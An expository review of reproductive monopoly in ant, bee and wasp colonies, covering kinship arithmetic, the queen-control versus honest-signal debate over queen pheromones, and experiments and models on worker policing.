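# Queen control, worker policing and reproductive monopoly in social insect colonies

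## What is a reproductive monopoly, and why is it a puzzle?

A honeybee colony in summer consists of one queen, tens of thousands of her daughters and far fewer males. The daughters are the workers. They clean cells, feed larvae, guard the entrance and collect food, and they also have ovaries. *The evolution of extreme altruism and inequality in insect societies* (Ratnieks and Helanterä, 2009) describes a large colony as having 50,000 females able to lay eggs and one queen who is mother to all the females and 99.9% of the males. While she is present, only between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 workers lays eggs, according to *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008). That is about five to 50 workers in a colony of 50,000.

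In a reproductive monopoly, one or a few colony members produce nearly all the offspring although others could breed. Most colonies of ants, bees, wasps and termites have one, but it is not always as complete as the honeybee's. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) collected genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps whose workers have functional ovaries. They included only queenright colonies, which have a functioning queen. Workers produced between zero and 85% of the males, depending on the species, and less than 10% in 72% of the species.

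### Castes, and sons without fathers

Queens and workers are castes, which means that they differ in body and in work. In honeybees they do not differ at the start. The same female egg can give rise to either, depending on what the adult workers feed the larva. The queen grows to about twice a worker's size, mates early in adult life and fertilises eggs from stored sperm for as long as she lives. A honeybee worker does not mate at all. Elsewhere the gap is narrower, and in some paper wasps an adult female can still mate and take over the nest. (Termites have workers of both sexes, and both sexes have two parents.)

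In most animals a female who never mates has no offspring. In ants, bees and wasps she can still have sons, because unfertilised eggs become males and fertilised eggs become females. This system of sex determination is called haplodiploidy. Females have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, while males have a single set from their mother.

In the honeybee, a single gene with many versions determines sex. *Recognition of polymorphic Csd proteins determines sex in the honeybee* explains that an egg with two different versions develops as a female, and an unfertilised egg, which has only one, develops as a male. Inbreeding makes it more likely that a fertilised egg will receive the same version twice and also become a male. Such males are sterile, and nurse bees usually kill them early in development, as *Quantitative Analysis of Sex-Specific Feminizer (fem) Transcripts During Honey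 Bee* notes.

An unmated worker can therefore have sons but, outside a few unusual lineages, not daughters. Honeybee workers no longer mate, which largely explains the queen's monopoly over daughters. The puzzle is her near-monopoly over sons, since thousands of workers in the nest could also produce them.

### Counting kinship

Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share genes than two random members of the population. For a worker, it can be calculated as the probability that a given relative carries, by descent, the same gene copy as one picked at random from her.

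Her son receives half of her genes, so the chance is 0.5. Her brother has no father, so he shares the copy only if she received it from their mother (probability 0.5) and their mother also passed it to him (0.5), which gives 0.25. A full sister has the same 0.25 chance through their mother, plus a chance through their father. He has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter, so any copy the worker received from him is also in her sister. Half of the worker's genes come from him, which adds 0.5 and brings the total to 0.75.

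Honeybee queens take many mates, and this dilutes the kinship among their daughters. Suppose that a queen has k mates, each fathering an equal share of the workers. Two workers picked at random still have the 0.25 that comes through their mother. They have the same father with probability 1/k, so the father's side now contributes 0.5/k:

r = 0.25 + 0.5/k

Relatedness is 0.75 with one mate, 0.5 with two and 0.3 with ten, and it never falls below 0.25. In real colonies some fathers have more daughters than others, so researchers replace k, the number of mates, with an effective number, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each father's share of the daughters. *Neonicotinoid pesticides can reduce honeybee colony genetic diversity* gives both formulas. If one of two mates fathers 90% of the workers, the effective number is 1.22 and relatedness is 0.66.

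Ten mates is a round figure for a honeybee queen, and probably a low one. Tarpy, Caren and Delaney (2023), in *Meta-analysis of genetic diversity and intercolony relatedness among reproductives*, list average effective mate numbers between 13.6 and 20 for five American datasets, and *Introduction of Varroa destructor has not altered honey bee queen mating success* reports about 30 mates per queen in Hawaii. The higher figures hardly affect the argument, because relatedness falls only slightly beyond ten mates, to 0.29 with 13.6 equal mates and 0.27 with 30.

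In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton published a rule that connects these numbers to behaviour. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act that reduces the actor's offspring by C and increases those of a recipient of relatedness r by B when rB > C. This is because an individual passes on genes through both its own offspring and the extra offspring it helps its relatives produce. Its inclusive fitness is the sum of the two, with relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness.

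According to Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a young female does better by helping her mother than by leaving to breed when the number of extra siblings she helps rear, times her relatedness to siblings, exceeds the number of offspring she gives up, times her relatedness to offspring. If her mother mated once and rears equal numbers of each sex, her relatedness is 0.75 to sisters and 0.25 to brothers. The average is 0.5, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring, so a female who could have reared four young alone does better by staying if her help adds at least five siblings. If the colony has ten fathers, her average relatedness to siblings is 0.275, and she would have to add eight.

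Hamilton pointed out that a female is more closely related to her full sister (0.75) than to her own daughter. He suggested that this might explain why so many Hymenoptera (the order of ants, bees and wasps) live in colonies with helpers, and why the helpers are always female. This explanation is too simple, because a female's relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25, which cancels the advantage unless helpers favour sisters. If they do favour sisters, the proportion of females in the population rises, so each male has more mates and a brother becomes more valuable. As Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen (2019) recall in *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis*, when there are three females to every male, a sister, a brother and an offspring are all worth the same to a female. The historical record also gives the idea little support. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies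 with haplodiploid genetics* counts some 10 to 20 origins of colonies divided into breeders and helpers, about half of them in species without haplodiploidy.

Single mating looks more important. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where one female founded the colony after mating with one male and never mated again. If so, honeybee queens must have evolved to mate with many males after sterile workers already existed.

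### The puzzle

If a worker eats a male egg laid by the queen and replaces it with her own, her relatedness to the male that the colony rears rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The number of mates the queen has had does not affect this gain, because neither the worker's sons nor her brothers have fathers. Hamilton's rule can explain why workers stay at home and rear siblings, but it less easily explains why they let the queen produce the males when they could stay, help and also lay a few eggs.

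Kinship predicts some restraint, because if every worker laid eggs and none worked, the colony would die and the layers' sons with it. But honeybee workers show nearly total restraint, even though their relatedness to each other is only about 0.3. If kinship alone held workers back, we would expect the most complete restraint among the closest relatives, and the honeybee does not fit that pattern.

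Ratnieks and Helanterä explain that Darwin struggled to see how individuals that leave no offspring could evolve at all, when natural selection works by accumulating small inherited changes. It was not clear that their altruism was itself a puzzle until Hamilton's work about a century later.

### Conflict over males and conflict over caste

Evolutionary biologists say two parties are in conflict when different outcomes would maximise their inclusive fitness, whether or not they ever fight. Bourke distinguishes this potential conflict from actual conflict, such as fighting or egg-eating. In one of Bourke's examples, workers in a colony with many fathers would gain by rearing their full sisters as queens in preference to their half-sisters, but the conflict remains potential because they cannot tell the two apart.

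The conflict over male parentage concerns whose unfertilised eggs the colony rears. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son. The queen's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a worker's son. Each therefore gains by replacing the other's male eggs with her own. A worker's relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. These values assume that queens lay nearly all the males in the population. Where workers lay most of them, a male's genes contribute more to later generations, and all the values for males rise, up to double, without changing their order.

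The conflict over caste fate begins earlier in life, when a female larva develops as a queen or a worker. If she becomes a queen, she can have offspring related to her by 0.5. If she becomes a worker and a full sister takes the queen's place, the new queen's offspring are her nieces and nephews, related to her by 0.375, or by only 0.125 if the new queen is a half-sister. She therefore gains, in evolutionary terms, by becoming a queen herself. The adults do not gain in this way from any particular larva becoming a queen, and they lose if too many do, because queens do no work.

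How many female larvae become queens depends greatly on who controls their caste. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) compares honeybees with stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*. In honeybees, adult workers control the larvae's food, and about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. In *Melipona*, the larvae determine their own caste and roughly a tenth of the females become queens, but the workers kill most of these queens or chase them out soon after they emerge.

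*Conflict resolutions in insect societies* (Ratnieks, Foster and Wenseleers, 2006) also describes conflicts over the sex ratio, the rearing of queens and, in species where every adult can breed, the breeding positions themselves. But male parentage and caste fate are the conflicts that bear most directly on a honeybee queen's monopoly, and they arise at different points in a worker's life. A female who has become a worker can no longer have a colony of her own, but she can still have sons.

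### The colony as a reproducing unit

A honeybee colony reproduces by swarming, which no single bee could do. A queen leaves with thousands of workers to start another colony. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler had facts like this in mind when he called insect colonies "superorganisms" and compared the queen to an egg and the castes to the tissues of a body. *Revising the Superorganism* lists his reasons: the colony acts as a cohesive unit, persists, develops and, in some species, is what reproduces.

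Reproductive monopoly is harder to explain in a colony than in a body. The cells of a body descend from one cell and, mutations aside, are genetically identical, so a liver cell loses nothing by leaving reproduction to the egg or sperm. A colony is a family, and the values above show that its members can gain at one another's expense. When they act on this, the colony loses labour. Hammond and Keller cite workers that spent time laying eggs and competing for dominance when they might have been foraging or tending brood. This is why Bourke includes reduced internal conflict in the definition of a biological individual, alongside parts that depend on one another and work towards common reproductive goals. On his account the process can reinforce itself, because less conflict allows larger and more productive colonies, and in a larger colony any one worker has a smaller chance of replacing the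 queen.

Boomsma, another evolutionary biologist, gives conflict a smaller role. He argues that where a founding pair stayed together for life, a helper was equally related (0.5) to siblings and to offspring, so there was no conflict to resolve when permanent worker castes first appeared. Control of worker laying would then be a later refinement. Bourke accepts that the equality holds for the decision to stay and help, but points out that it fails for caste fate, where the relevant values for a larva are 0.5 and 0.375. His arithmetic seems right, but it shows only that interests differed, and Bourke himself thinks mothers or adult workers could probably often determine a larva's caste before the larva could influence it. The disagreement is about origins, and both accept that the conflicts exist in colonies today.

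Several mechanisms could maintain a monopoly. A fertile queen produces pheromones, chemicals that change the behaviour or physiology of other colony members, and workers may stop laying in response. Workers or the queen may eat worker-laid eggs. A breeder may hold her position by force. The adults may give most larvae too little food to become queens. Workers may also have lost the sperm receptacle, which they need to store sperm, or both the receptacle and the ovaries. A colony can combine several of these mechanisms. Honeybee workers, for example, both ration the larvae's food and eat one another's eggs.

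## Do queen pheromones control workers or inform them?

Workers that have lost their queen often start to develop eggs within weeks. In *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants*, Brunner, Kroiss and colleagues (2011) kept colonies of four ant species with and without queens. Within six weeks, every queenless colony contained several workers with active ovaries, while no colony with a queen of the workers' own species contained any. Ant queens rarely attack their workers except in very small colonies, so workers' ovaries probably stay inactive in response to a queen pheromone. Biologists disagree about why workers respond to it.

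Under the queen control hypothesis, the pheromone keeps workers' ovaries inactive even though the workers would gain inclusive fitness by laying. Under the honest signal hypothesis, it indicates that a fertile queen is present, and workers hold back because laying would not increase their inclusive fitness. Other workers might eat their eggs, for example, or the colony might lose more from the work they stop doing than they gain in sons. The pheromone can shut down the ovary completely under either hypothesis, but a worker that could not smell it would gain fitness under queen control and lose fitness under honest signalling.

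### The argument from resistance

Keller and Nonacs argued in 1993 that queen control could not last, and Brunner and colleagues explain why. Suppose a pheromone suppresses workers against their interests, and a mutation makes some workers insensitive to it. Those workers lay eggs and pass the mutation to their sons, so it spreads. Selection then favours queens that make more of the chemical or a different one, and workers evolve resistance to that too. After many rounds of this arms race, queens should have complicated blends that differ even between closely related species.

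An honest signal should change more slowly, because workers gain nothing by resisting it. Workers might then respond to the queen of a related species as well as to their own. The signal must also follow fertility closely, because workers would do better to ignore the scent if failing queens smelled the same as fertile ones.

The argument depends on workers being able to evolve resistance without much harm to themselves. If they need the same receptors or hormones for something else, a worker insensitive to the pheromone might do badly, and control could persist. Complicated blends could also evolve without conflict between queens and workers. For instance, where males use the same scent to find mates, selection against mating with the wrong species would make related species smell different.

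Brunner and colleagues tested the predictions by moving worker pupae between colonies, so that some workers emerged under a queen of another species. Genetic tests showed that queens had produced all 114 males in the single-species colonies. But in five colonies where *Temnothorax unifasciatus* workers lived with a *T. nylanderi* queen, the workers produced 165 of the 191 males. In the reverse arrangement, *T. nylanderi* workers mostly refrained from breeding. Across the experiment, workers with a foreign queen still bred less than workers with none, which Brunner and colleagues interpret as support for honest signalling. The support is rather weak, because a slow arms race could give the same result. The mixed colonies may also have contained workers of the queen's own species, which could have attacked the foreign workers or eaten their eggs.

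### The honeybee's blend

The honeybee has the best-known queen pheromone and is the hardest case for the honest signal hypothesis. The queen makes most of the pheromone in the mandibular glands in her head. Its main component is the acid 9-ODA, the first honeybee pheromone that chemists identified. In 1988, Slessor and colleagues found four more compounds that strengthen its effect: two mirror-image forms of a similar acid, 9-HDA, and two smaller components, HOB and HVA. Together the five make up the queen mandibular pheromone.

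The blend attracts young workers, who form a retinue of about ten around the queen and feed her, lick her and touch her with their antennae. According to Maisonnasse, Alaux and colleagues (2010), in *New insights into honey bee (Apis mellifera) pheromone communication*, these workers then spread it through the colony when they touch other bees or share food with them. As the colony grows, the blend spreads less efficiently, and workers begin to build cells for new queens. The blend also affects comb building, learning and the age at which workers change tasks.

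A worker detects 9-ODA with an odour receptor that is probably AmOR11 (Oliveira, Oi and colleagues, 2015, *The origin and evolution of queen and fertility signals in Corbiculate bees*). How this affects the ovary is harder to trace. Holman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative transcriptomics of social insect queen pheromones*, found that exposure to queen pheromone changed the activity of 322 honeybee genes, but the result does not show which of them hold back the ovary and which respond to its inactivity. Juvenile hormone controls insect development and stimulates egg production in many adult females, but it may not be the link in honeybees, where it appears to have lost its main role in reproduction and instead influences which tasks workers do as they age.

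Queens can inhibit workers without 9-ODA. Maisonnasse and colleagues removed the mandibular glands from virgin queens before the glands had begun to secrete, and gave other queens a sham operation. They caged each queen with 150 day-old workers and kept other cages of workers without a queen. After 15 days they dissected 20 workers from each of the 55 cages, without knowing which treatment each bee had received.

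| Queen in the cage | Workers with inactive ovaries | Workers with well-developed ovaries |
|---|---|---|
| Intact glands | 81% | 4% |
| Glands removed | 82% | 3% |
| None | 52% | 28% |

The queens without glands had no detectable 9-ODA, but they still had some 9-HDA and normal amounts of HOB. Queens also produce other compounds elsewhere on the body, so several chemicals seem able to have the same effect. Even in the queenless cages, about half the workers had inactive ovaries after two weeks.

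Larvae also inhibit workers by releasing E-β-ocimene, a volatile compound that mated queens produce too, and an ester called ethyl palmitate. About 5,400 nanograms of the ester per bee is enough to inhibit the ovaries, but a queen produces only 330, so hers could at most add to the effect of other compounds. *Age and QMP exposure affect the nutritional preferences of caged Apis mellifera* (Bracuti, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the mandibular blend as one of several overlapping inhibitors. Some of this overlap fits the honest signal hypothesis, because young larvae are good evidence that a queen was laying a few days earlier.

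Other features of the blend look more like the product of an arms race. It has many components from several glands. One of them, 9-ODA, is a keto acid, and of the 16 bee species that Oliveira, Oi and colleagues compared, only the honeybee uses keto acids as a fertility signal. But 9-ODA also attracts males, which could explain equally well why it is unusual. Oi, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of juvenile hormone in fertility and fertility-signaling in workers*, cite evidence that most components of the blend reduce worker reproduction even when given singly. This counts against an arms race, in which workers should have become resistant to the older components.

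It is also unclear how closely the blend follows fertility. McAfee, Alcazar Magaña and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in honeybee queen pheromones revealed by LC-MS/MS*, found more 9-HDA, HVA and linolenic acid in older queens than in younger ones, and HVA also increased with ovary mass. Only the link with ovary mass bears directly on honesty, since older queens are not necessarily more fertile. The queens in the gland experiment also inhibited workers even though they were virgins that had never headed a colony. A honeybee queen's scent may therefore be a more reliable sign of her presence than of how many eggs she is laying.

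### Synthetic hydrocarbons

Research on ants and wasps has concentrated on cuticular hydrocarbons, the waxy compounds that coat an insect's body and keep it from drying out. Fertile females usually carry a different mixture from infertile ones. To test whether workers respond to a particular compound, researchers can synthesise it and give it to queenless workers.

In 2010, Holman and three colleagues identified 3-MeC31, a chain of 31 carbon atoms with a small side branch, as a queen pheromone in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. More fertile queens carry more of it. The synthetic version inhibited the ovaries of queenless workers and made them less aggressive towards objects coated with it.

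Motais de Narbonne, van Zweden and colleagues (2016), in *Biological activity of the enantiomers of 3-methylhentriacontane*, later tested both mirror-image forms of the molecule on workers from eight colonies of the same species. They divided each colony's workers into groups of 50 and gave each group a small glass rod in place of a queen. The rods in the treated groups carried 100 or 200 nanograms of 3-MeC31, about as much as a real queen. After 19 applications over 26 days, the researchers dissected 1,335 workers. Both forms, alone or mixed, reduced the proportion with developing eggs.

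3-MeC31 also strongly reduces egg development in workers of a distant relative, the yellow meadow ant. Holman, Lanfear and d'Ettorre (2013), in *The evolution of queen pheromones in the ant genus Lasius*, divided workers from six colonies into 18 groups and treated a glass "queen" in each group daily for 30 days. Workers exposed to 3-MeC31 averaged 0.3 developing eggs in their ovaries, against 1.1 for workers exposed only to the solvent. Workers exposed to an unbranched hydrocarbon of the same length, which also becomes more abundant as queens mature, averaged 0.97. Workers therefore do not respond in the same way to every compound that accompanies fertility.

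Both hypotheses predict an inhibitory effect, so these experiments cannot decide between them. Comparing species is more informative. Holman, Lanfear and d'Ettorre measured hydrocarbons in 11 *Lasius* species and concluded that compounds of the 3-MeC31 type had evolved more slowly than the others. When they grouped the hydrocarbons by chemical type, closely related species had queens with similar hydrocarbons (a correlation of 0.59 between genetic and chemical distance), but workers showed no clear relationship. An arms race should produce the opposite pattern. However, they sampled only one to three queens for most species.

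Van Oystaeyen and colleagues (2014), in *Conserved Class of Queen Pheromones Stops Social Insect Workers from Reproducing*, extended the evidence to a wasp, a bumblebee and a desert ant. In the common wasp, four hydrocarbons inhibited workers' ovaries. In the buff-tailed bumblebee, they removed the queens from small colonies of about 20 workers and applied one of five compounds typical of fertile females. Four esters had no effect, but pentacosane (C25), an unbranched chain of 25 carbon atoms, reduced ovary development. The daily dose was 467 micrograms, which they estimated to be twice what a queen carries.

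They also collected published data on the chemicals that distinguish fertile females in 64 species of ants, bees and wasps. Saturated hydrocarbons, the class that includes C25 and 3-MeC31, were the most common. They inferred that queen pheromones evolved from fertility cues in a solitary ancestor that lived about 145 million years ago. If so, workers have responded to the same kind of compound for far longer than we would expect if queens and workers were in an arms race. For most of the 64 species, however, the evidence is a correlation between scent and fertility, and nobody has tested whether the chemicals affect workers' ovaries.

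### The bumblebee dispute

The bumblebee result soon became controversial. Holman (2014), in *Bumblebee size polymorphism and worker response to queen pheromone*, first repeated part of the experiment. He had co-authored the original paper but had taken no part in its bumblebee work. He removed the queens from ten mature colonies of about 300 workers each and treated half the colonies with 2 micrograms of C25 a day, roughly a hundredth of what a queen carries. After 14 days he dissected 502 workers without knowing which treatment they had received. Most had no developing eggs, but the treated workers had significantly fewer than the controls, whatever their body size.

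Amsalem and colleagues then tested a related species, *Bombus impatiens*. They gave groups of three workers a high or low dose of C25 or of one of two similar hydrocarbons, and counted the eggs laid over ten days. They found no significant effect on egg laying and suggested that the theory of conserved hydrocarbon pheromones should be re-examined.

Holman, van Zweden and colleagues (2017), in *Conserved queen pheromones in bumblebees*, replied that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Treatments averaged fewer than 14 groups of workers, and some had only four. Colonies were unevenly represented across the treatments, which mattered because their workers differed in size and larger workers laid more eggs. The low dose was about one ten-thousandth of the amount of hydrocarbons on a live queen. Amsalem and colleagues had also compared every treatment with every other, and correcting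 for so many comparisons makes real differences harder to detect.

Holman and colleagues reanalysed the data, comparing each hydrocarbon only with its control. They found that the high dose of C25 halved the number of eggs and delayed laying by 55%, but only in workers that had spent more time with a queen before the experiment. In workers with little such experience, the high doses instead reduced the proportion with fully active ovaries. The average size of the largest developing eggs did not change significantly in either group.

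The criticism of the original conclusion is convincing, because a small and unbalanced experiment cannot establish that a pheromone has no effect. The case that the pheromone does have an effect is weaker, because the effects appear in different measures for different groups of workers. Holman and colleagues call the results patchy and their reanalysis inconclusive.

Later work makes the bumblebee look less like the ants. Orlova and Amsalem (2021), in *Bumble bee queen pheromones are context-dependent*, found that a queen's scent inhibited workers only when her offspring were present and the workers could see her. None of the three cues had an effect alone. This is difficult to reconcile with Holman's replication, in which C25 worked after he had removed the queens, although his colonies probably still contained brood. In the 2019 study of gene activity, queen pheromone changed the activity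 of only one gene in the buff-tailed bumblebee, compared with 135 and 290 in two *Lasius* ants. C25 may well contribute to inhibition in bumblebees, but the evidence that it is sufficient on its own is much weaker than the evidence for 3-MeC31 in ants.

### What could keep the scent honest?

Any female, fertile or not, would seem to benefit from producing a scent that reduces competition from other females. One explanation for why the scent still reliably indicates fertility is that producing it puts too much strain on a female in poor condition. Another is that the same hormone controls both egg production and scent, so a female cannot easily change one without the other.

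Oliveira, Vollet-Neto and colleagues (2017), in *Hormonal pleiotropy helps maintain queen signal honesty in a highly eusocial wasp*, investigated the second explanation in the common wasp. Egg-laying queens had 88 times as much juvenile hormone in their blood as virgin queens and 325 times as much as workers, which suggests that the hormone supports egg production in queens. The researchers treated workers with methoprene, a synthetic substitute for the hormone. After 13 days, the workers' scent was between a fertile worker's and a queen's, and those with developed ovaries had more of all four hydrocarbons known to inhibit workers. Precocene, which blocks the hormone's production, tended to shift the scent slightly the other way.

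But methoprene did not affect how far the workers' ovaries developed. Even workers with undeveloped ovaries acquired more of two of the four queen hydrocarbons, so the treatment made infertile workers smell more fertile than they were. The experiment therefore shows that juvenile hormone influences scent, but it does not show the link with fertility in workers that the explanation depends on.

Oi and colleagues looked for a subtler effect by measuring the largest egg cell in each of 290 treated workers. Egg cells were larger after methoprene than after precocene, but neither group differed significantly from the controls. The workers' scent again shifted towards the queen's. Methoprene also makes the eggs that workers lay smell more like queen-laid eggs. These results make a modest link between hormone and fertility in workers plausible, but it looks much weaker than the link in queens.

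Juvenile hormone also has different effects in different species. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, *The role of juvenile hormone in regulating reproductive physiology and dominance* reports that high-ranking workers with experimentally raised levels had more regressed ovaries. In the Argentine ant, *Vapor-phase (S)-methoprene alters cuticular hydrocarbons in the Argentine ant* (2026) found that methoprene reduced one class of branched hydrocarbons in queens by 19%, whereas it had increased many branched compounds in wasp workers. A shared hormone could still keep the scent honest in each of these species, but the details would have to differ.

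### Beyond hydrocarbons

The claim that hydrocarbons are a universal queen signal now looks too broad. *Pheromonal Regulation of the Reproductive Division of Labor in Social Insects* (2020) points out that experiments have confirmed their effect on ovaries in only a handful of species. It also warns that chemists may have neglected compounds from glands because hydrocarbons are abundant and easy to detect. For example, *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant* (2026) lists three compounds from the queen's venom sac that attract workers, and none of them is a hydrocarbon. The known termite queen pheromones that inhibit other breeders are not cuticular hydrocarbons either.

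Sweat bees are a more direct counterexample. In two species of *Lasioglossum*, workers recognise queens by ring-shaped molecules called macrocyclic lactones. In *Queen Recognition Signals in Two Primitively Eusocial Halictid Bees*, Steitz, Brandt and colleagues (2019) coated workers of one species with the amounts of these lactones that distinguish a queen, and other workers became more submissive towards them. These bees have small colonies and castes that differ little, so they may resemble early insect societies more closely than honeybees do.

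Steitz and colleagues also found that queens' antennae do not respond to some of these lactones. We would expect this if the pheromone suppressed any female that could smell it, because a queen would need protection from her own scent. *Lasius niger* queens have no such protection, as Holman and colleagues found that 3-MeC31 slightly reduces a queen's own egg production. Since the brood carries the compound too, they suggest that both queens and workers use it to adjust their laying to the number of young and the presence of other breeders.

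The clonal raider ant has a similar system without any queens. All the females alternate between laying eggs and caring for larvae. In *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect*, Piqueret, Weissflog and colleagues (2026) identified a volatile compound from the larvae that stops adults from laying. A synthetic version worked as well as the scent of live larvae. Because the females reproduce clonally, adults and larvae are almost genetically identical, so neither has much to gain by manipulating the other. A pheromone can evidently shut down reproduction even where there is hardly any conflict to drive an arms race.

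## Why do workers destroy other workers' eggs?

A few honeybee workers lay eggs even while the queen is present, and other workers usually eat those eggs within hours. When workers stop other workers from breeding, by eating their eggs or attacking the layers, biologists call it worker policing. Queen policing is the same behaviour by the queen. A worker that eats her sister's egg destroys a relative, and if she lays no eggs herself, she has no offspring to replace it. On kinship alone, she gains only if she is more closely related to the male the colony rears instead.

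### The two-mate threshold

Because males have no father, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker. Average relatedness among workers is 0.25 + 0.5/k when the queen has k mates, so a worker's average relatedness to her nephews is:

r = 0.125 + 0.25/k

Her relatedness to the queen's sons is always 0.25, so the two values are equal when k is 2.

| Queen's mates | Relatedness among workers | To another worker's son | To the queen's son |
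|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the queen has mated with one male, replacing a nephew with a brother lowers a worker's relatedness to the male that the colony rears by 0.125. If she has mated with ten, the same replacement raises it by 0.1 on average. In a colony with ten fathers, one worker in ten is a full sister, whose sons are related to her by 0.375, and the rest are half-sisters, whose sons are related to her by 0.125. A worker able to tell them apart would do better to spare her full sisters' eggs.

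As before, k is the effective number of mates. The threshold falls below two if several related queens share the colony.

None of this reduces a worker's genetic interest in her own sons, to whom she is related by 0.5. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker does best in terms of kinship by laying eggs herself and eating those of other workers. If all the workers eat one another's eggs, hardly any of them has a son.

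*Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument to Starr, who suggested in 1984 that workers should interfere with each other's reproduction when the queen has more than two effective mates. In 1987, Woyciechowski and Łomnicki calculated how genes for the workers' behaviour would spread and reached the same threshold, with interference giving neither an advantage nor a disadvantage at exactly two mates. In 1988, Ratnieks modelled the spread of a rare gene for policing and again found a threshold of two, but he also considered what would happen if policing changed the number of offspring a colony could rear.

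### Moving eggs between colonies

The honeybee was an obvious species for testing the prediction because its queens have many mates. In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher took male eggs that workers had laid in queenless colonies and put them in colonies with a queen. *Inclusive fitness theory* (Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster, 2001) describes how researchers move the eggs into a comb from the test colony, put queen-laid eggs in neighbouring cells, return the comb and count how many eggs of each kind remain.

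Honeybee workers discriminated strongly against worker-laid eggs, allowing fewer than one in 100 to develop. They treated larvae alike whether the mother was a queen or a worker, so a worker's son is probably safe from policing once he hatches.

Foster and Ratnieks later used the same method with the common wasp, in three trials with two colonies. After one hour, 106 of 120 queen-laid eggs remained, but only four of 120 worker-laid eggs did. After 16 hours, 80 queen-laid eggs and no worker-laid eggs remained.

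### How often do honeybee workers lay?

These experiments show that workers destroy eggs supplied by researchers, but not how often they have the opportunity in an undisturbed colony. Ratnieks (1993), in *Egg-laying, egg-removal, and ovary development by workers in queenright honey bee colonies*, looked for eggs that workers had laid themselves. He confined each queen to the lower part of the hive with a mesh that workers could pass through, and put drone comb, which has larger cells for males, in the upper part. According to Bee Culture's *A Closer Look*, daily inspections found about one egg per 16,000 drone cells. Workers removed 85% of these eggs within a day, and only 2% hatched.

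The mesh may have affected the result. Workers rear new queens more readily above such a mesh than below it, which suggests that the queen's pheromone reaches them less well there. Workers could also have carried some of the queen's eggs above the mesh.

In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) avoided both problems by studying four full-sized colonies in which the queen could go anywhere. He chose queens with an uncommon form of an enzyme that most of their mates lacked. For its first day an egg contains only its mother's forms of the enzyme, so a worker must have laid any egg with a form the queen lacked. Visscher put drone comb in the middle of the nest and collected the eggs either within two hours or after a 16-hour night. After correcting for workers whose eggs he could not distinguish from the queen's, he calculated that workers had laid 2.75% of the two-hour eggs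 and 0.29% of the overnight eggs.

Both figures are too low as estimates of laying, because workers had already eaten some of the eggs. To find out how many, Visscher put 92 worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. About 2.6% of the remaining eggs disappeared each minute, so half had gone in 27 minutes. At that rate, an egg laid at a random time during a two-hour interval has a 31% chance of surviving to the end of it, and for a 16-hour interval the chance is 4%. Dividing the observed percentages by these chances gives 9% and 7%. The best single estimate is that workers lay 7.4% of the male eggs, but the data are consistent with anything from about 4% to 14%.

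Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. If workers lay 7% of the male eggs, their share falls about seventyfold between laying and adulthood. Visscher thought a worker could lay five to ten eggs a day at most, and calculated that fewer than 0.01% of workers, or fewer than four in a colony of 40,000, could account for all the worker-laid eggs.

The estimate depends on 12 eggs that the queen could not have laid, seven of them from one colony. Visscher found no significant differences between colonies, but so few eggs would probably not have revealed any. If workers kept removing eggs at the same rate for the three days an egg takes to hatch, none would survive, so either they are less strict with older eggs or some worker-laid eggs are more acceptable from the start.

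Policing is easier to watch in the small nests of the tree wasp. In *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks made the first direct observations of both queen and worker policing in unmanipulated colonies. Workers laid half of the male eggs, but only about 10% of the males in this species are workers' sons.

### Policing when nephews are closer kin

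European hornet workers destroy each other's eggs. When Foster and colleagues moved eggs into hornet colonies with a queen, only one of 79 worker-laid eggs remained after 16 hours, compared with 46 of 72 queen-laid eggs. Relatedness alone would not favor this policing, because the effective number of mates per queen is only 1.1, which makes a worker more closely related to other workers' sons (about 0.35) than to the queen's sons (0.25). Policing must therefore have some other benefit in this species.

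Foster, Gulliver and Ratnieks (2002), in *Worker policing in the European hornet Vespa crabro*, suggest that policing makes the colony more productive by eliminating harmful conflicts over reproduction. Hammond and Keller point out that if workers laid freely, the colony might end up with more male brood than it can rear, and workers might mistakenly replace the queen's female eggs with their own male eggs. Over many generations, policing could also reduce these problems by making it so that workers no longer gain by laying eggs. However, policing takes time, and workers sometimes eat the wrong eggs.

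The Cape honeybee provides some support for the efficiency explanation. Its workers police each other's eggs even though they gain nothing in relatedness by doing so, since workers' unfertilised eggs develop into daughters (thelytoky).

Olejarz and colleagues calculated how large the gain in efficiency would have to be. Let z be the fraction of workers that police, E(z) the number of new queens and males that the colony produces relative to a colony without policing, and Q(z) the proportion of males that are the queen's sons. A rare dominant gene for policing can enter a colony in two ways. If the queen carries one copy, half of her daughters police. If one of her n mates carries it, 1/n of them do. The gene spreads when:

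½ [Q(1/n) + Q(½)] × E(1/n) × E(½) > 2 − E(½) − [1 − Q(1/n)] × E(1/n)

If policing has no effect on efficiency, every E equals 1 and the condition reduces to Q(½) > Q(1/n). More police mean more surviving sons for the queen, so this is true when ½ is greater than 1/n, meaning the queen has more than two mates. The model therefore reproduces the original threshold only in this special case. With exactly two mates, the condition becomes E(½) > 1, and any gain in efficiency allows policing to spread.

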